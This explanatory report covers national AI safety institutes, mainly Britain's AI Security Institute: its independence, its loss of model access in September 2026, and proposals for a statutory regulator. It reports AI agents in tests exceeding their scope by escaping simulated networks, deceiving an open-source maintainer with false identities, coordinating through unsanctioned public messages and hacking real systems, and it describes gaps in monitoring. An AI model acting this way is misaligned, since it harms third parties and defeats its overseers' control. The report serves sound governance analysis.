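# National AI safety institutes and governance bodies: mandates, independence and evidence of effect

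## What national AI safety institutes are for, and what independence means

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, usually without power to enforce rules. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They rely mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Most institutes sit inside a ministry, and most get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Both facts affect how far the public can trust an institute's reports and whether an unfavourable report changes anything.

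### Why governments wanted their own tests

In 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a chemical weapon had little choice but to ask the company that built it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used this problem to argue for a state testing body in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October that year (Sunak, 2023). He said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were those developing it. They did not always understand what their models might become capable of and had reason to race one another, so he argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

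The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British body's founding document, reports that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the big AI companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Developers had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they told one another. The government also argued that it should do some of the testing itself, because a tester can't judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon without knowing what real help would look like, and states keep that knowledge secret.

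The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency for telecommunications and information policy, says in *Independent Evaluations* that firms may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. It adds that pressing firms to publish their internal reviews may backfire, presumably because people write less candidly for an audience. That is an argument for a separate outside evaluation rather than for publishing the internal one.

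Sunak wanted testing to come before regulation, asking how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* links the new testing bodies to the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. The harms of a technology are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are plain, the technology is hard to change. Testing is a way to learn about those harms sooner. Sunak still expected that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Three years on, the British institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

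The gap in knowledge has not closed either. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal Science in August 2026, Thorsten Holz described how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that research models had got out of their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies with reporting this, but wrote that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

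### From Bletchley Park to an international network

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, put £100 million into it, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The launch coincided with an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart on the first day, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

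On the second day of the meeting, ten countries, the European Union and the leading developers endorsed a voluntary agreement on joint testing of the next generation of models, before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the text of that agreement, gives developers the job of testing their own models and governments the job of ensuring outside evaluation of models developed within their countries. Most of the companies present were American, so the agreement left the main job of checking them to the US government, even though Britain had convened the meeting. Other governments could still protect their own citizens from models in use in their countries.

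Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives present, welcomed the testing commitments but told Axios that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (*Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023). Other civil society groups wanted governments to regulate existing harms first.

Other governments soon set up similar bodies, though not all on the same model. Japan established an institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had an institute or similar body by that October. It groups only the British, American and Japanese ones as a single model, that of a technical government body focused on safety and without regulatory powers. Singapore had given the role to an existing research centre, France put more weight on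 innovation, and the European Union's AI Office was a regulator that also ran evaluations. In November 2025 Australia announced plans for an institute that would work alongside existing regulators, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement from a summit in Seoul that May. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's notice, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.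 The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The ten members stayed, and the Network continued with the narrower work its new name suggests. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 it presented its first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluations comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability and what records to keep. It is useful to people who run evaluations, but it does not oblige any government to run one or any company to undergo one.

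### Four kinds of body

Arguments about AI oversight often run together bodies that can do quite different things.

A testing institute examines products and reports what it finds. Euro NCAP, for example, which several European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, crashes new cars and publishes star ratings. It cannot take a one-star car off the market, so it relies on buyers and manufacturers to care about the rating. It can buy the cars it tests from dealers, which gives it an advantage over an AI safety institute, which cannot buy a model that is not yet on sale.

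An advisory or coordinating group brings experts or officials together to advise ministers or to get ministries to work to one plan. It does not examine products. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, for example, advised ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic. They considered its advice but did not always follow it.

A regulator can set or enforce binding rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve a new drug before any company may sell it in the United States, and it can inspect the factory. A private auditor has no such authority of its own. A listed company pays the accounting firm that checks its books, and the firm's influence comes from the law that requires an audit and from its freedom to refuse a clean opinion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a similar system for AI in Britain, with the national accreditation service certifying private testing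 firms.

A body can belong to more than one of these groups, as the European AI Office does. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) placed itself in the first group, writing that it was "not a regulator" but offered "a secondary check" on developers' own work.

### What an institute does, and how a pre-release test runs

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the early institutes into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. Research includes developing better tests and making models safer. Standards work ranges from software that other testers can reuse to guidance for developers, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on managing the risk of misuse. Cooperation means exchange with other governments. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces shared information on frontier risks and plans to explore staff exchanges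 and coordinated evaluations. Institutes also advise their own governments. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Not every institute does all of this work; Japan's announced early on that it would leave research and development to others and use their tests.

The fullest public account of a pre-release test is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published about a year into the institute's work. Other institutes' tests may differ in the details.

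The test starts with an access agreement. An ordinary customer has what engineers call black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading replies. The UK institute asks for a good deal more:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for the public;
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off;
- the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on the testers' own examples;
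- regular talks with the engineers who know the model best, and the developer's own test results.

Without these, a tester may learn that a model declines to help with a weapon and never find out whether it could.

The agreement also has to protect the tester. If the developer logs the prompts, it learns the test questions, and a later model might be trained on them. The institute therefore wants guarantees against logging. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that outsiders cannot fully trust evaluators' independence or results when the evaluators lack privacy.

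Before the model arrives, the institute's staff set out in writing the tasks, the scoring and the baselines (how human experts, novices or earlier models perform on the same tasks), and draft the form of the final report. Like preregistration in medical trials, this guards against fitting the conclusions to the data. It also saves days when a release date is close. To keep the work secret, the institute gives each company and each test a code name and involves only staff who need to know.

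The testing then runs in tiers. Automated question sets and tasks come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result triggers a second tier of another one to two weeks, in which staff probe the model by hand and devise new attacks on its safeguards. The third tier can take several weeks. It adds full red-teaming, where specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and sometimes "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The institute called this scheme a work in progress. A problem that the first tier misses does not trigger the later ones, and the institute listed such false negatives as an open scientific question. It also conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a motivated attacker might.

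An institute's last step is to report its findings to the developer, before release if possible. Developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute declined to designate any system "safe", gave its feedback without warranty and left the decision to release with the company.

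### Six questions about independence

That same account describes the institute as both an independent evaluator and part of a government department. These descriptions are consistent because "independent" has several separate meanings. Six questions distinguish them, and the answer to each may differ between law and practice.

1. Who can abolish the body? A minister who creates an institute by announcement can close or redirect it the same way. A statutory body, which an act of the legislature creates, lasts until the legislature votes otherwise.
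2. Who appoints and removes its head? A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can dismiss only for stated causes, can publish an awkward finding and still have a job. One who serves at a minister's pleasure has to think about it.
3. Who pays? The money may come from a ministry's yearly budget, from a levy on the industry or from fees that the tested company negotiates. It matters as much who can cut the sum as who provides it. When the UK government promised its institute funding for the rest of the decade, it did so on condition that the institute kept demonstrating the need.
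4. Who decides what to publish? Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test is a test that developers can train for. Canada's institute has argued for openness about purpose and method, while holding back details such as weapons-related data. The trouble is that a reader cannot tell a prudent omission from a convenient one.
5. Who controls access to models? Usually the developer, but not always. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had done their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, in a reversal that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took as a sign of a softer American stance.
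6. What follows from a bad finding? A regulator can block a product. An institute may have nothing to do but tell the company and hope, unless some rule or prior commitment attaches a consequence to the result.

A good answer to one of these questions does little to make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a director with complete job security is independent but can do little without models to test.

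### Independence from government and from industry

A body can be independent of ministers but beholden to companies, or the reverse. The early institutes chose to be close to government, and Araujo and colleagues think this helped them against industry. Companies that refused government testing risked tougher rules later. Public money and a public mandate made capture by private interests less likely, and other agencies could share secrets with an institute that they would never have shared with a charity. But being close to government also exposes an institute to politics, because an institute inside a ministry works to the ministry's priorities, which may include attracting the companies it tests.

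Moving the testers out of government removes government pressure but tends to replace it with pressure from industry. The new body still needs money, staff and models, and the industry controls much of all three. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of people at evaluation organisations who worry about losing access to models if they speak out. A commenter who disagreed with much of the post thought this was one of its better criticisms. The same commenter was less worried about staff moving between companies and their overseers, as happens in finance, because expertise is rare and has to come from somewhere. That seems right up to a point, but it applies to government institutes too. The UK institute's founding document anticipated secondments from companies.

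The trade-off eases when a body has a statutory right to examine models and is funded by a levy whose size companies cannot negotiate, because it then depends much less on developers' goodwill or a minister's yearly approval. However, Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first institutes avoided much political difficulty because they lacked such powers. A body that can delay a major product should expect far more attention from lobbyists and ministers than one that writes reports.

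## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Bloomberg has described Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). But AISI can't compel anyone to do anything, so it is a good test of how far money, skill and good relations can take an institute without legal power.

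### Status, money and people

The institute has no legal existence separate from the government. Ministers set it up by announcement, as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a later response to a parliamentary committee, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Parliament has not yet passed a law to do this.

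The government has since abolished DSIT, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now covers science and innovation. No official statement seems to name the institute's new parent department, and the evidence conflicts. At the end of November 2026 the institute's website still placed it in DSIT. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Whitehall, announced the institute's latest leadership change. The Cabinet Office and the new business department jointly issued *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the institute's work. The institute most likely answers to Narayan, who has a seat at the cabinet table. It is less clear which department holds its budget.

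That budget can be estimated at a little under $90 million from a comparison with the institute's American counterpart, which had about $15 million for the year. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, and its staff at more than three times. The technical team has grown quickly. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gives just over 30 researchers, and Narayan spoke in October 2026 of "over a hundred" technical experts.

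The AI Security Institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its letter to the prime minister in November 2026. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director, according to Transformer. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She then stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving is no longer the institute's chief scientist.

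### From safety to security

The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its remit at the same time. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the government had removed bias from the institute's work entirely. Biased systems can already affect decisions about hiring, lending and policing, whereas many of the dangers the institute studies have not yet occurred.

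The change probably affected the institute's future work more than its existing tests. Its first published results, from April 2024, covered cyber ability, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' capacity to act autonomously, all of which fit under "security". Critics lost the prospect that the world's best-equipped public testers would also examine everyday harms.

In a Commons debate in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed to a related gap. She said, in remarks that Westminster Brief reproduces, that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. The government's side had already argued in the debate that other rules apply to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under its provisions on illegal content. That division of labour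 is reasonable if the other regulators have enough staff to do their part. Testing whether a model can help with weapons provides little evidence of what an image generator will produce for millions of ordinary users.

### How it gets models without the power to demand them

The institute gets unreleased models by asking developers for them. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on 6 October 2025 that they were working voluntarily with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. Three weeks earlier, the UK institute had described the "deep system access" that developers gave it.

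Companies have several reasons to agree. Skilled testers help them find vulnerabilities and fix them before a system is in wide use, an argument Narayan made to Computer Weekly. Few outside firms could offer the same service, because few have both AI researchers and access to government secrets. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers.

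Recruitment has been essential to this. In a November 2026 article reviewing its record, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government although it pays less than the private sector. A company would learn little from testers less able than its own staff, and would have less reason to put up with the delay.

Developers also find it easier to be frank with a body that can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* argues that the institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. But the possibility of regulation also helps, because it gives companies that value the voluntary system some reason to keep it working. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August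 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a legal requirement.

### The loss of access in September 2026

These incentives all concern the companies. In September 2026 it was the companies' own government that got in the way.

That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test these models either. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

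Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Both companies declined to comment.

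Stan, following Politico, calls the instruction a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so it had good reason to take even a request seriously.

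On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of that report, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The Straits Times reported that representatives of President Trump and of the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. It is unclear from the reports of the reversal whether US agencies still test each model first.

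The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld the model before Politico's story appeared. Even 17 days is longer than the first tier of a pre-release test, which can take up to two weeks. Access was restored in October, but if Kelly's account is right, the institute had already lost its chance to examine the three models of 22 September before their public release.

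The episode shows that voluntary access depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its government. Britain had been getting more access than the agreement at Bletchley Park promised. That agreement made each government responsible for ensuring outside tests of models developed in its own country, so Washington's position did not clearly depart from it.

A British law would solve only part of the problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It also notes that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the White House then told an American company to withhold the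 model, the company would have to choose between obeying its own government and selling in Britain, and it might well stop selling there for a while.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should do more work that doesn't depend on early access, and suggest, for example, research into how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Such work would make the institute more resilient, but it would not make up for what the public loses when nobody outside the United States can check a model before release. They also think Britain is well suited to act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

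### Inspect and the institute's other tools

The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, a free, open-source framework for running evaluations, which it released in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with a correct answer or a description of what counts as success. The solver determines how the model approaches each task. It may send a single prompt or let the model write code, run it, read the result and try again. The scorer marks the outcome by comparing it with the stored answer or by having another model grade it.

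Keeping these parts separate lets a tester change one and hold the others fixed. For example, a tester can give the same biology questions to five models, or to one model with and without a search tool. Another laboratory can then repeat the test exactly. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. Even with the same software, two teams may still report quite different scores from the same questions if they give a model different tools or a different number of attempts.

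The institute's specialists supply the tasks that Inspect runs. To measure hacking ability, they use "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute wants to find the upper limit of what a model can do in these challenges, so it tests under permissive conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, these included access to the open internet and the removal of some safety filters.

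### The test that reached a real software project

On 28 July 2026 the institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AI agents working on two of its cyber challenges had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

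In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, which other agents found and used. The attempts against people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026).

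The institute declared an incident, ended the tests and published an account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It acknowledged that nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and that its monitoring was not designed to watch a run in progress. It also acknowledged that the tasks were close to impossible, which may have led the agents to try more inventive methods. The institute said that in future its staff would have to justify internet access case by case, that live monitoring should block actions outside a test's scope, and that test designers should assume a capable model may exceed its instructions.

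Both organisations published fuller investigations on 23 October. The institute's post (AISI, 2026) examines how far the model's own failings contributed. The technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated the targets as part of the simulation, on grounds that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when a model describes the situation as unreal in its reasoning.

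Anthropic judged its model's behaviour to be severe, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums it up as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic criticised its own model and the institute criticised its own test environment, which makes both accounts more believable. Anthropic could have blamed only the missing filters and the open internet connection, and the institute could have blamed only the model.

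Still, the only investigators were the body that ran the test and the company that built the model. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the affair was a publicity stunt for the developers. There was no separate investigator to settle the question. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, publicly warned that detecting an incident afterwards is not enough and called for real-time oversight. But the centre is the institute's partner and has no formal role in inspecting it.

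The AI institute has no equivalent of the Health and Safety Executive, the separate regulator that can inspect government laboratories handling lethal viruses and shut down unsafe work. The public learned about the July incident because the institute chose to publish it, much as the public learns about incidents inside AI companies. The Commons committee wants mandatory incident reporting, and there is a good case for applying that duty to public testers as well as developers.

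### How independent the institute is

The institute has few safeguards for its independence from government. Ministers renamed it and narrowed its work in 2025 without a vote in Parliament, and they could close it the same way. They oversee its senior appointments, and its directors do not appear to have fixed terms or special protection from dismissal. All of its funding comes from departmental spending, which ministers can reduce.

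The institute seems to have more freedom to publish in practice than it has formally. The August report came out within a week, even though it embarrassed the institute and, by extension, the government. But no law gives the directors a right to publish over a minister's objection. It is unknown whether they could do so in a serious disagreement, because no such dispute has become public.

The developers control access and, as became clear in September, so does the White House. The Commons committee notes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action when the institute and a developer disagree about safety. This is one reason for the proposals to create a statutory regulator alongside the institute.

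The case for keeping the institute inside government is nonetheless strong. Researchers have accepted lower pay to work there, probably in part because their findings reach people who can use them. Intelligence agencies can share secrets with them. Leung's two jobs let the institute reach the prime minister directly. When access disappeared, a cabinet-level advocate could take the matter up with Washington, where a charity or a private auditor would have struggled to get a hearing.

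The same closeness creates conflicts of interest. As adviser, Leung worked on economic growth as well as national security, and when she stepped down Narayan thanked her for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. She therefore helped to lead the testing of AI companies' products while advising a government that wanted AI investment. Nothing suggests that this distorted a test, but the arrangement had no safeguard in case the two jobs conflicted. If the institute moved into a department for business and trade, its parent department would face the same tension.

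The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, offers a precedent for protecting experts' independence while keeping them close to government. It depends on the Treasury for money and works closely with its officials, but an act of Parliament gives it a duty to publish and a right to government information. The chancellor also needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. Similar terms would protect the AI institute's directors and reports while letting its staff keep working closely with ministers and secret information. However, intelligence agencies and developers may speak less freely to a body that can publish against a minister's wishes. The law would have to let the institute withhold dangerous details without letting ministers use secrecy to suppress its findings.

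## Proposals for a separate British AI regulator

Nobody in Britain can demand an unreleased model, make a company report an accident or stop a release, and a law protecting the institute's directors and reports would not change that. Several proposals would give those powers to a new regulator and leave the institute as a research body.

### The law that Starmer's government considered

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising to legislate on AI. The King's Speech that month committed ministers to seek requirements for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) traces that promise through the next two years. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI.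 In January 2025 the government agreed with the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models, SCL reported.

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Keir Starmer had considered a law requiring testing before release, but that the plan had lapsed. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and no AI bill had reached Parliament.

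Starmer's ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which was a smaller step than creating a separate regulator. Statutory status would have made the institute harder to abolish but given it no power over a company that refused to cooperate.

A law requiring frontier models to be tested would also have been narrow. The Tony Blair Institute thought a narrow bill should concentrate on building regulatory capacity and understanding the public-safety risks of frontier AI. It wanted any such bill to come with a plan for everything else, because existing regulators also need more money, expertise and powers. The two parliamentary committees that reported in autumn 2026 differed in roughly the same way, as one began with the harms AI systems already do to ordinary people and the other mainly with the most capable models.

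### The human rights committee's regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). The report describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately harm Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and cameras that recognise faces in public without consent. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but none coordinates the others. A worker marked as unreliable by an algorithm might have a complaint for the data protection regulator, the equality regulator or an employment tribunal, and may not know that an algorithm was involved.

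The committee wants Parliament to establish a single, independent oversight body by law. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would be the central place to raise concerns about AI, and it would oversee AI firms and monitor harms. It would also write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market.

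The proposed regulator's authority would cover the whole supply chain. For example, an employer might screen job applicants with a tool that a software firm has built on a large developer's model. The committee objects that the large developer can pass legal liability down to the employer, who usually has less money and is less able to find flaws in the model. Under the committee's proposals, all three would have due diligence duties that vary with their role and the seriousness of the risk.

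The duties would also rise with the system's risk. Software for planning a party would face light rules, while a system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. The committee would ban some uses, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. Parliament would write the principles into the act and leave the detail to codes, which are quicker to change.

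Such a broad regulator would have the advantage of being able to trace complaints about different products to a single model they all use. But its job would be enormous. Approving recruitment software requires quite different staff from deciding whether a frontier model can evade human control, and routine applications could easily take time away from the rare and difficult ones. The AI Security Institute already does work close to this assessment of frontier models, so the new regulator would have to borrow the institute's experts or compete for them.

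### What the Commons committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster, opening its inquiry on 13 October 2026 and publishing *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. On the first day, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety concerns that led them to leave. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) records that the MPs put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then heard from the institute and senior officials. The committee identifies ten gaps that it wants the government to close, four of which concern what a public body can make a company do.

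**Access to models.** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible, but points out that such cooperation doesn't guarantee access or disclosure. The other three powers depend heavily on a legal right of access, because a regulator can hardly judge a company's safety claims or block a release without having seen the model.

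**Independent verification.** A dispute involving the committee soon illustrated this gap. Anthropic had let METR, an American non-profit evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic blacked out parts of the published report, and on 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full text.

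Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that their absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied under the same title and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

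Anthropic had done more than British law required. It had given outsiders access, and it broadly agreed with findings that it called serious. But it also decided how much of the evidence Parliament could read. A statutory regulator could have the right to read such a report in full and a duty to keep its commercial secrets confidential, which is how competition authorities already treat companies' papers.

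**Incident reporting.** In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask what reporting rules applied to such an event and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

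The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, would fill part of this gap by requiring organisations such as energy suppliers, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. However, the duty seems to fall on the victim of an attack, not on the developer whose agents carried it out. If a model broke out of a test but damaged nothing, there would be no victim to report it, although a regulator would badly want to know.

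When the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer decides whether to deploy it. A regulator with the power to halt deployment could overrule the developer, but it would first need a standard to apply, and the committee lists the lack of an agreed threshold for acceptable risk as a separate gap. The regulator could order a company to switch off a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not recall an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download and copy it. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models.

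### One body or two

The simplest way to create a regulator would be to turn the institute into one. ControlAI proposes this, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The regulator would be "independent" but sit under the science department, which no longer exists. The department's disappearance illustrates why the founding law would have to settle who can reorganise the regulator.

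The Commons committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and argues that both need protection. This counts against giving the institute regulatory powers, because engineers who talk openly to its testers might call in lawyers if those testers could fine them. The committee also wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision.

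Keeping the jobs apart would also avoid a conflict of interest. The institute advises developers on how to strengthen their safeguards. If it also had to rule on whether those safeguards were good enough, it would be judging its own advice, and it might be slow to admit that a fix it had recommended did not work. If it had been the regulator in July 2026, it would have had to decide whether to penalise itself for its testing accident. British aviation avoids this problem because one body investigates crashes, with no power to punish anyone, and another licenses the airlines.

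One argument against a second body is that it would need experts who are very hard to find. Few people in Britain outside the institute could do the work of its technical staff. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, worried that British regulators had too little money compared with the developers. The shortage of experts also produces conflicts of interest, and a new regulator would recruit from the same small group. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former adviser on AI to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

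Two bodies might also test the same model twice, which would delay its release, and every extra copy of an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. Some regulators combine the two roles. The British medicines regulator, for example, licenses vaccines and tests batches of them in its own laboratories.

The argument that a separate regulator would protect developers' cooperation with the institute is probably weaker than its supporters think. A law could require developers to provide most of what they now give the institute voluntarily. It could not compel frank conversation, but that would be a smaller loss. Separation would not fully preserve that frankness either. Developers would soon treat the two bodies as one if the institute passed everything it learned to the regulator, but the regulator would have no evidence if the institute passed on nothing.

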